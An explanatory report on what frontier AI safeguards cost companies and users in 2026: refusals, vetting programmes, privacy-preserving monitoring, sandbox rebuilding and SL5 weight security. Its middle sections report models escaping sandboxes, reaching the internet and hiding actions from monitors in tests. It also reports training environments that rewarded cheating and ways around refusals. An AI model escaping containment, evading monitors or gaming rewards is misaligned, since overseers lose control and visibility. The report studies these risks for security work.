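To get Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check, a physical security key and stricter account settings that disable passwords. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. The rules are meant to prevent theft, since an account with looser model safeguards is worth more to a thief. But even an individual who meets these requirements can't get reduced refusals on Astra, because Blue doesn't include it and individuals can't apply for Red.

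Loosening the outer safeguards may not be enough either. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests with requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% in the Blue version, which removes the cybersecurity checks around the model, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model available through Red, answered 95%. To serve these users, OpenAI had to provide a different model as well as vet them.

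OpenAI has said it does not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, according to CyberScoop. But any vetting programme involves some such decisions, and Daybreak's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large security firm can show this more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small free software project.

Anthropic runs two verification programs. In September, its Cyber Verification Program offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research, but at that point it had only its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, so a virologist in Nairobi or Berlin could not use it, whatever their credentials.

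Appeals are meant to correct the mistakes that remain. Anthropic takes reports through its apps and a form, and OpenAI asks customers to send support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Reviewing appeals for all 50,000 mistaken blocks in the example, at five minutes each, would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. An appeal is also of little use to an analyst who is blocked while responding to an attack.

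Users can only appeal a block they know about, but telling them about blocks can lead to more wrongful ones. After complaints about safeguards on Fable 5 that users couldn't see, Anthropic agreed to make them visible. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warns that visible safeguards are easier to get around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

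### Monitoring without keeping data

Some customers object both to refusals and to the records that safeguards require. Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider deletes each request and answer after processing them. This suits a bank or law firm but prevents the provider from connecting one request with another.

At a briefing reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's head of product policy described how conversations that each look like ordinary research can together suggest preparation for an attack. For instance, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds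 of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

Anthropic first responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and similar models from June 2026, even for customers who had zero retention with its other models. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk, particularly if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why regulated companies objected. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change contracts, and strict rules often govern who may read legal files or drug-safety reports.

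OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, proposed a way around the conflict called Private Safety Processing. It works in four steps:

1. The customer's requests and answers stay on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests.
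3. If they find any, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the problem but not the text, and decides whether to act.
4. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and can choose to show OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

The customer therefore has to do much of the checking. If most flags are false, as in the example of rare harm, the customer's staff will spend most of their review time clearing colleagues who did nothing wrong. OpenAI has to judge a case without the evidence unless the customer shares it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges that such systems still face.

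The promise also has exceptions. By November, OpenAI's documentation included Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models. In one version, OpenAI keeps the text encrypted and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. In another, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it to prevent or investigate severe risks.

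Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, about two weeks after OpenAI. The system lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and review the flags themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who use their own accounts pay their cloud provider for the storage. Customer review works well against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, but it offers less protection if the customer is misusing the model.

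In November the system was still rolling out. Anthropic's *Covered Models* kept 30-day retention as the default and offered eligible customers zero retention as a temporary arrangement. The classifiers still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored text to search for an attack spread over several days.

### Do users leave over refusals?

The dispute over data retention shows that large customers can change a company's safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to drop the requirement to pushback from enterprises, and OpenAI had just offered those enterprises an alternative. But they objected to having data stored, which doesn't mean they would leave over an occasional refusal. A refusal harms a bank much less than breaking a promise to its clients.

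There is little evidence about the effects of refusals themselves. Anthropic's announcements about Fable report how often the safeguards intervene, but not how many people use the model less afterward. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 shows that a refusal can lead a capable customer to use another model, but Hugging Face is only one company, was in an emergency, and had unusual expertise in running open models.

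Counting cancelled accounts would also miss some of the effect. Talos suggests, among other options, that customers keep using a leading cloud model for most work and automatically send any request it refuses to a less restricted model they control. A customer who does this still pays the AI company and appears in its figures as a satisfied user. The safeguard has not stopped the task, and the customer has paid for a second system to get around it.

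## What does it take to build the systems and staff them?

Blocked requests mostly affect customers, but a company's engineers and researchers have to build the safeguards and respond to their alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work in 2026. OpenAI rebuilt the computing environments where it trains and tests its models, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Both companies also held back work on new models, which may well have cost them more than the engineers' time did.

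### OpenAI's rebuilding

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code. Its engineers then reviewed the workloads (training runs, evaluations and other computing jobs) one by one to decide which could safely resume and which needed changes first.

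The company set new requirements and began putting them in place:

- Jobs that execute code written by a model need stronger sandboxes. So does software that only processes a model's output, because a harmful output could take control of it.
- Network controls separate risky jobs from the internet and from OpenAI's other internal networks.
- Engineers removed shared services that attackers might exploit and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them.
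- OpenAI is improving its security logs and using its own models to attack the new boundaries continuously.

Removing a shared service can be a lot of work. If 100 jobs download software through the same server, an agent that takes over the server may be able to reach all of them. Shutting down the server closes that path, but it also breaks the jobs until engineers give them another way to get software.

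OpenAI applied the strictest rules to Astra and to all work related to cyberattacks. When the company announced the changes on 18 August, some workloads were still waiting to move, and safety and alignment research was first in line. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI took extra time to check that the launch was safe.

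OpenAI attributes the "great cost and delays" to its new security standards, which took "substantial engineering work" to meet. Engineering accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI also held back the largest run to gather evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (2026), the company also halted some internal projects because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities.

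Despite the August work, a configuration error let a research model reach the internet in September, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI tested them by having its strongest models try to break out. In passages quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI reports that the models escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could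 trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Even a company that builds its sandbox carefully may therefore have to find and repair faults in other people's software.

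Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

### Why isolation costs more when it comes late

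If a company sets isolation rules before its researchers build anything, the researchers write each new job to fit the rules. If the rules come later, engineers have to find out what every existing job connects to, decide which connections it needs, build safer replacements for them, and change and test the job. Some connections will be undocumented, and engineers may discover them only when something breaks.

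Moving existing workloads to a new security system can take much more work than fitting each new workload to rules already in place. In a hypothetical company with 300 workloads, if an engineer needs four days to move each one, the move takes 1,200 days of work, or eight working weeks for a team of 30. If fitting a new workload to existing rules takes half a day, the same 300 would have needed only 150 days of work, spread over the years in which researchers created them. Moving them later also delays the research, which these totals don't include.

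Anthropic had a similar problem with its reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice tasks a model trains on and the software that scores its attempts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) explains that by spring the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating. Engineers also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. They traced this to configuration mistakes and found other problems in "messy code accumulating over time".

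In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying software while the teams that owned the environments tested and fixed them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after repairs. The work was mainly quality control and partly security, but Anthropic believes it may have prevented worse behaviour by its models.

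Adding isolation early slows researchers from the start and may protect against the wrong danger. OpenAI already had measures to protect model weights, as its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes, but protecting weights from theft does not by itself stop an agent from attacking someone else's systems. Anthropic says its internal use of agents grew to a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring "weren't built for". Part of the cost of adding isolation late therefore comes from new capabilities that the companies had not planned for, and thrift alone would not explain it.

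### Taking engineers away from other work

Anthropic also began transferring engineers in April, about three months before it discovered that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

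Researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security, joining the 150 or so product engineers, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, the teams set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data.

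After the July discovery, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to detect escape attempts. At the end of August, most training was running again, but some environments still needed human review or an updated classifier. Anthropic says its own internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, which happened in an outside partner's test environment. The spring effort had largely missed tests in outside environments.

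This work is hard to express as a share of staff. In 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, but that figure excludes product engineers on loan. The company's August post doesn't give its total headcount. If it had 5,000 employees, 150 engineers would be another 3%, though some of them worked on reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also says that many of its safety goals need large efforts across departments, so counting only the security team would understate the labour involved.

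Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. That month it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These employees would otherwise be building the next model, so their salaries understate what the company gives up.

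Hiring is slower and seems to bring in fewer people at a time. According to an automatically written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists in July. In an earlier recruitment post, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company told people with a strong background in machine learning that they needed "no specific safety experience". This may be because few candidates have both skills, or because the company considers safety work easier to teach than machine learning.

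AI models can do some of this work. According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Claude is helping it write replacements for software from outside suppliers. At one hour per issue, 18,000 issues would take one person about ten years of full-time work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Each fix may therefore take less labour, but models also find more issues to fix, and the companies still need people to decide which changes are safe.

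### Slower research

Isolation and access controls still take time after engineers build them. A researcher who once copied a file directly may now need a colleague's approval. A program that used to download a software library from the internet has to get it from an internal store, and if the library isn't there, someone has to check it and add it. When a company removes permanent access rights, researchers have to request access each time they need it.

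These delays are short but affect many people. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day, the company loses 250 hours a day, or about as many as 31 people work in a day. The loss is greater if a researcher has to wait for an answer before starting a job that runs overnight.

Logs require storage, and someone has to maintain the systems that collect and search them. But cutting back on records and monitoring can delay the discovery of a break-in. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened.

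### People to judge the alerts

Automated monitors eventually pass some cases to people. Take a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day and whose monitors refer one task in 10,000 to human reviewers:

- The reviewers receive 100 alerts a day.
- If two people spend half an hour on each alert, they need 100 hours a day, or 36,500 hours a year.
- A reviewer who works 220 days a year and spends six hours a day on alerts provides 1,320 hours.
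- The company therefore needs about 28 reviewers.

If each review takes 40 minutes instead of 30, the number rises to 37.

Reducing false alarms saves staff only up to a point, because serious alerts can arrive at any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,760 of them, so keeping one position filled day and night takes five people, even if only one alert arrives a week. The OpenAI teams that receive the most serious alerts can be on call at home, which costs less than staffing a desk. But they have to understand the system well enough to judge within 30 minutes whether to stop an expensive training run.

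When Anthropic's classifier for test environments detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to hurry to prevent harm, but a false alarm ends a legitimate task before anyone has reviewed it.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings, which should catch more faults but will probably make each warning take longer to review. It also expects the teams that own the environments to help make the automated checks more precise, which would reduce the number of warnings.

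### What delay costs

Anthropic has put off its next base model to improve security. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, discloses a delay of more than a month in pre-training, the first stage of training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

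Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced what appears to be the same delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow work on alignment as well as security. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

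A rough calculation suggests that a delay could cost more than staff. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), or about $3.8 billion every six weeks. Most of that would continue during a delay, because customers keep paying for existing models. If a six-week delay eventually cost 5% of six weeks' revenue, the loss would be about $190 million. Employing 150 engineers for three months, at an assumed $1 million each per year, would cost $37.5 million. The delay would cost about as much as the engineers if it reduced six weeks' revenue by 1%.

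The 5% is a guess, and lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit. Computing is Anthropic's largest expense, and serving fewer customers takes less of it. But the company has to reserve much of its computing capacity years in advance, so it may not save much in the short term. It could use chips meant for a delayed training run to serve customers or run other experiments.

The loss also depends on what competitors do. Mathur cites Amodei's view that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks, unless its rivals paused too. They may not pause. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could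 delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Some observers doubt that Anthropic is giving up much by delaying training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and nobody will be able to check when training starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because some investment funds had to buy the shares that day and the filing had disclosed a delay a month earlier.

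Anthropic has reasons to describe what it gives up for safety differently to different audiences, since a large sacrifice may impress regulators and job candidates but could worry investors. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches, wrote in October that holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that in its filing the company downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

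The companies have not published enough information to add these costs up. OpenAI gave no figure for its "great cost", and the experts' estimate in Fortune covers only the computing for its investigation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that category is broad enough to include customer traffic as well as sandboxes and monitors. Even a separate figure for security spending would leave out much of the cost, because company accounts don't record the features that the reassigned engineers never built or the customers who chose a rival's newer model. The company would also have to decide how much of some work to count as a safeguard, since fixing a training environment can make a model both safer and more useful.

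## What would protection against state attackers cost, and how soon could it be ready?

Protection against the most capable states (SL5) would take years. A group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies wants to make it available by 2028 or 2029. By comparison, Anthropic's delay to its next base model, partly to protect the weights better, is weeks long. The few published cost estimates for SL5 are rough, and one is tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities.

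### What a thief gains

A stolen model runs without the company's classifiers and monitors. RAND (2024) points out that to use the model, the thief needs only its architecture and enough computing power. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief who has the weights might work it out from them. RAND put the cost of computing at under $5 per million tokens. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million.

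Someone who steals a model's weights also gets its trained refusals, but can train them away. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish describes how his organisation, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Meta had published that model's weights, and it was not very capable even then. Retraining a larger model would cost more, though probably still very little compared with building one. The original developer can't correct the stolen copy or switch it off.

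### What changes between SL3 and SL5

RAND lists the minimum measures it would expect at each level. The table shows some of those that change most.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting at the weights | Staff use software that makes copying difficult | Hardware also limits how fast data can leave | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, and someone supervises every visitor |
| Equipment | Separate machines for the weights | Audited hardware, with encryption of the weights during use where available | Mathematical proof that key hardware parts work as designed |
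| Suppliers | Security to match the company's own | Only approved software may run | Only the company itself or an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The number of layers matters because state attackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, an attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. Real failures are rarely independent, because one bribed administrator may open several layers at once.

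From SL4 upwards, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so companies may have to change how their data centres are set up. At SL5 a company would also have to restrict access to the weights much more tightly and invest heavily in testing and backup layers. RAND expects some of this work to take years. It also recommends developing new security hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing the weights.

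RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next. But a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should identify the measures that take a long time early and start on them in parallel.

### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings and chips

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. This version covers only those slow items that companies must plan years ahead, such as construction, hardware and staff vetting. Later versions will add the many other controls that SL5 needs, drawn largely from existing US government rules. The task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

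These are some of the draft's requirements:

- The network that holds protected models has no connection to any outside network. Systems that work directly with the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second.
- Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers can't try out code there interactively, though they can run untested experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the closed network.
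- Every room with access to the network has a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding against radio signals. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and there are no cameras or microphones.
- Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter these rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present.
- AI chips in the enclaves must be able to keep their memory closed to the computer that hosts them, and must encrypt the data they send to one another.

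The two-person rule alone requires ten people with the highest clearance for each room in constant use, because keeping one position filled day and night takes five. The rules for rooms also apply to any office where people can access the closed network, whether in San Francisco or elsewhere. A researcher in such an office would need the highest clearance or a constant escort, and would have to leave their phone outside.

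The limit on outgoing data works because a model is much larger than its answers. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about 230 days. The same limit lets through roughly 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 500 agents that each write 50 tokens per second. A company that wanted to run 500,000 such agents from the enclave would need a limit 1,000 times higher, and a thief could then copy the weights in under six hours. The draft suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

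This limit protects large files but not research ideas. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, notes in *Security* (2025), her talk on protecting data centres and weights, that an important secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

A company also can't serve a protected model to the public from the closed network. The task force has in mind a company close to automating its AI research, and it expects the most advanced models to become more valuable for internal research than for sale to customers. A company that wants to use a model for both would still have to give up some revenue or find another way to serve it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model can answer outside requests at all under SL5.

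A hypothetical data centre shows why the task force began with these requirements. A company settles the data centre's design in January 2027 and plans to open it two years later. In mid-2028 it learns that a foreign intelligence service is targeting its next model. It can hire guards and restrict access within weeks, but the shielding has to enclose whole rooms, so adding it would mean tearing up a nearly finished building. It is also too late to add security features to the chips on order, because their maker would have had to include them before finishing the design. If the company starts again with a building that takes two and a half years, it gets its protection at the end of 2030. If the original plans had included the shielding and the right chips, it could have had that protection in January 2029.

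Companies can't yet easily protect against state attackers by buying different chips. According to the task force, memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers don't design their chips to resist physical attacks.

Some requirements depend on research, which is harder to schedule than construction. Any text, code or images that enter the closed network could contain hidden instructions or poisoned training data. The draft requires companies to hold this material in a separate area and screen it, but the task force warns that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A company could finish its buildings on time and still fall short of SL5.

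### How long would it take?

The time estimates come from people with different purposes. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, was summarising RAND's early work in a talk. Thiergart and the standard describe the task force's goals. AI Lab Watch, a publication that follows AI companies' safety practices, reports impressions from conversations with security specialists. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a programme led by the US government.

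| Source | Time | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | As long as 5 years | Some of the research and development for SL5 | His understanding of RAND's work |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | 3 years, ideally less | Giving US companies the option of SL5 | The task force's goal |
| AI Lab Watch | A couple of years at least | Reaching SL5 without prohibitive expense | Conversations with specialists |
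| Nevo | 2 to 3 years | A national programme to create the option | A policy proposal |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, March 2026 | By 2028 or 2029 | Having the option, with up to six months more to activate it | The task force's goal, after nine months of workshops and research |

Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, and three years from Thiergart's is mid-2028, so the estimates agree better than they first seem to. But they are not independent. Ladish had talked with RAND's authors, and at least three of the security executives whom RAND thanks for their advice also appear in the standard's acknowledgements. None of the estimates shows how long each part of the work would take. AI Lab Watch says it doesn't know the details, and Ladish hoped someone would prove the five-year estimate wrong.

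Goals like the task force's also tend to be met late. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years and that the effort had started about three years late. In March 2026, the draft standard allowed until 2029.

Even 2028 could be too late for the task force's purpose. According to the standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by then. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, predicts on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research is largely automated.

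Companies also lack settled standards to follow at the lower levels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the way companies train large models. Those standards mostly rely on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre. But AI training moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside the building, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. Operators therefore have to treat the building like an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls.

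Official work has started. NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, held a July workshop that included talks on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has also drafted guidance on AI data centres and invited comments until 25 September. It adds that regulators have often built on NIST's security publications, so the draft could influence regulation even if it is voluntary.

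### What would it cost?

The draft standard contains no estimate of what a company would have to spend. Its $1 billion figure is the attacker's budget. In comparing the levels, RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from each level to the next.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them. The estimate covers whole AI data centres, some of which companies might have built anyway, and Nevo doesn't separate out the extra cost of SL5 security. If an ordinary data centre cost $20 billion and a secure one of the same size cost $25 billion, security would account for only $5 billion.

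Ladish guesses that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, but he warns that the guess is not well calibrated. A third of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure alone would be about $6 billion a year at the early 2026 rate.

Neither figure includes what a company loses by working more slowly. AI Lab Watch considers this the main reason SL5 would be so costly, and a company that accepted the slowdown when its rivals didn't would fall behind them. Training could suffer most, because the draft standard prohibits network connections between enclaves in different buildings and requires large transfers between them to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force admits that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative workaround, it suggests carrying training updates between buildings once a day.

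### Building the option first

Nevo, AI Lab Watch and the task force all propose that companies prepare for SL5 now but operate under it only when they need to. A company would put up suitable buildings, order suitable chips and develop the vetting and software, while its researchers carried on much as before. When a model became dangerous or valuable enough, the company would switch to the strict rules. The task force wants that switch to take no more than six months.

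Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that could run models but not train large ones. They would test the technology and could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. He argues that creating the option to use such facilities does not in itself slow AI progress. This is probably a little optimistic, because shielded rooms cost more than ordinary ones and staff have to be vetted regularly even if nothing else about their work changes.

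AI Lab Watch recommends that companies start with the security work that AI models can't speed up much, because models will probably speed up some of the other work a great deal before SL5 becomes necessary. Anthropic's use of Claude to help replace outside software suggests that models can speed up software work. They are less likely to speed up pouring concrete or the wait for a new chip design.

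A serious weakness of this option is that moving a model into an enclave doesn't help if someone has already stolen a copy. If a company trains a model under SL3 and only later discovers how capable it is, a state may have the weights before the six-month switch begins. To be safe, the company would have to decide whether to use an enclave before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

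### What companies have promised

In their own policies, the companies mostly commit to security below SL5. AI Lab Watch summarised three developers' plans as of 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its entry shows its earlier commitments.

| Company | Promised protection | Does it cover the most capable states? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | No |
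| OpenAI | A "High" standard that doesn't specify attackers, and a "Critical" standard to be defined later | Unclear |
| Anthropic | A standard against most attackers, and a later one against states | Yes in the later standard, but without details |

Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 for the point at which AI does nearly all AI research without people. Nevo found that the company planned only SL2 for a model that substantially increases someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Anthropic's standard at the time did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company, or employees who could request access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so excluding these employees left the standard short of SL3. AI Lab Watch argues that the exception for employees also lets in outsiders, because many attackers can break into an employee's account.

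All three policies also left room to do less if competitors did less. DeepMind presented its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their requirements if another developer went ahead without similar protection.

AI Lab Watch thinks companies need SL5 by the time their models make employees about ten times faster. Overall progress would then be perhaps three times faster, since research also depends on computing power. If a rival state could steal such a model immediately, the developer would have little time to spend on safety without losing its lead. Google DeepMind's strictest recommendation is about one level below SL5, and most of the other companies' policies fall further short. Actual security is lower still if Thiergart was right in 2025 that most leading companies were only just completing SL2.

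### Is SL5 premature?

AI Lab Watch says companies don't yet need security this strong. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case the money would be wasted. The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

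The task force accepts much of the argument about productivity. Thiergart said that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would make research prohibitively slow, and that engineers would not move to remote data centres. Many of these engineers are not US citizens, and companies can't easily replace them. She proposes adapting government methods rather than copying them, so the draft standard replaces government clearances with private vetting and lets offices connect to distant data centres. RAND similarly argues that well-designed software can let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, so fewer people need direct access to the weights.

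The argument that no defence can work is harder to answer, because nobody can test a private company against everything a leading state can do. Ladish agrees that such states can break into almost any target, but he points out that doing so is expensive and uses up software flaws they have spent millions to find, so they have to choose their targets. A defence could therefore discourage several operations even if one determined operation got through.

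Another objection is that SL5 will matter less if China catches up, because China would then have little reason to steal American models. Thiergart replies that a close race gives each side more reason to sabotage the other. An attacker could damage a model or its training data without stealing anything, and she thinks a company hit at the wrong moment might never recover its position.

The changes that make SL5 bearable for researchers may also weaken it. The task force doesn't know whether private vetting is good enough against a state that can bribe or threaten employees, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against such a state. If either protection is inadequate, companies would have to accept more of what the draft was designed to avoid, either government controls or limits on where people and computers can work.

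## Why might a company spend less than the risk warrants?

A company that protects its model pays the full cost, but other people get much of the benefit. If the company counts only its own losses, it will spend less than the public would want, even if it gets every estimate right. Customers who can't judge security, the advantages of waiting and pressure from competitors may reduce spending further.

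### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out a widely cited model of the decision. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- *z* is the new spending.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.
- *L* is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.

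The company chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The product is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and *z* is its cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The company should therefore stop spending when one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

"The Economics of Information Security Investment" (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) proves that, for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. On these assumptions, a company that would expect to lose $100 million without security spending should spend at most $37 million, and often much less.

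In one of the two families, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the company does best not to try. Gordon and Loeb give an example in which the potential loss *L* is $400,000 and spending makes sense only if the vulnerability *v* is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. If leading states can defeat any defence, as some of RAND's experts believed, a company that considers only its own finances has no reason to try to stop them.

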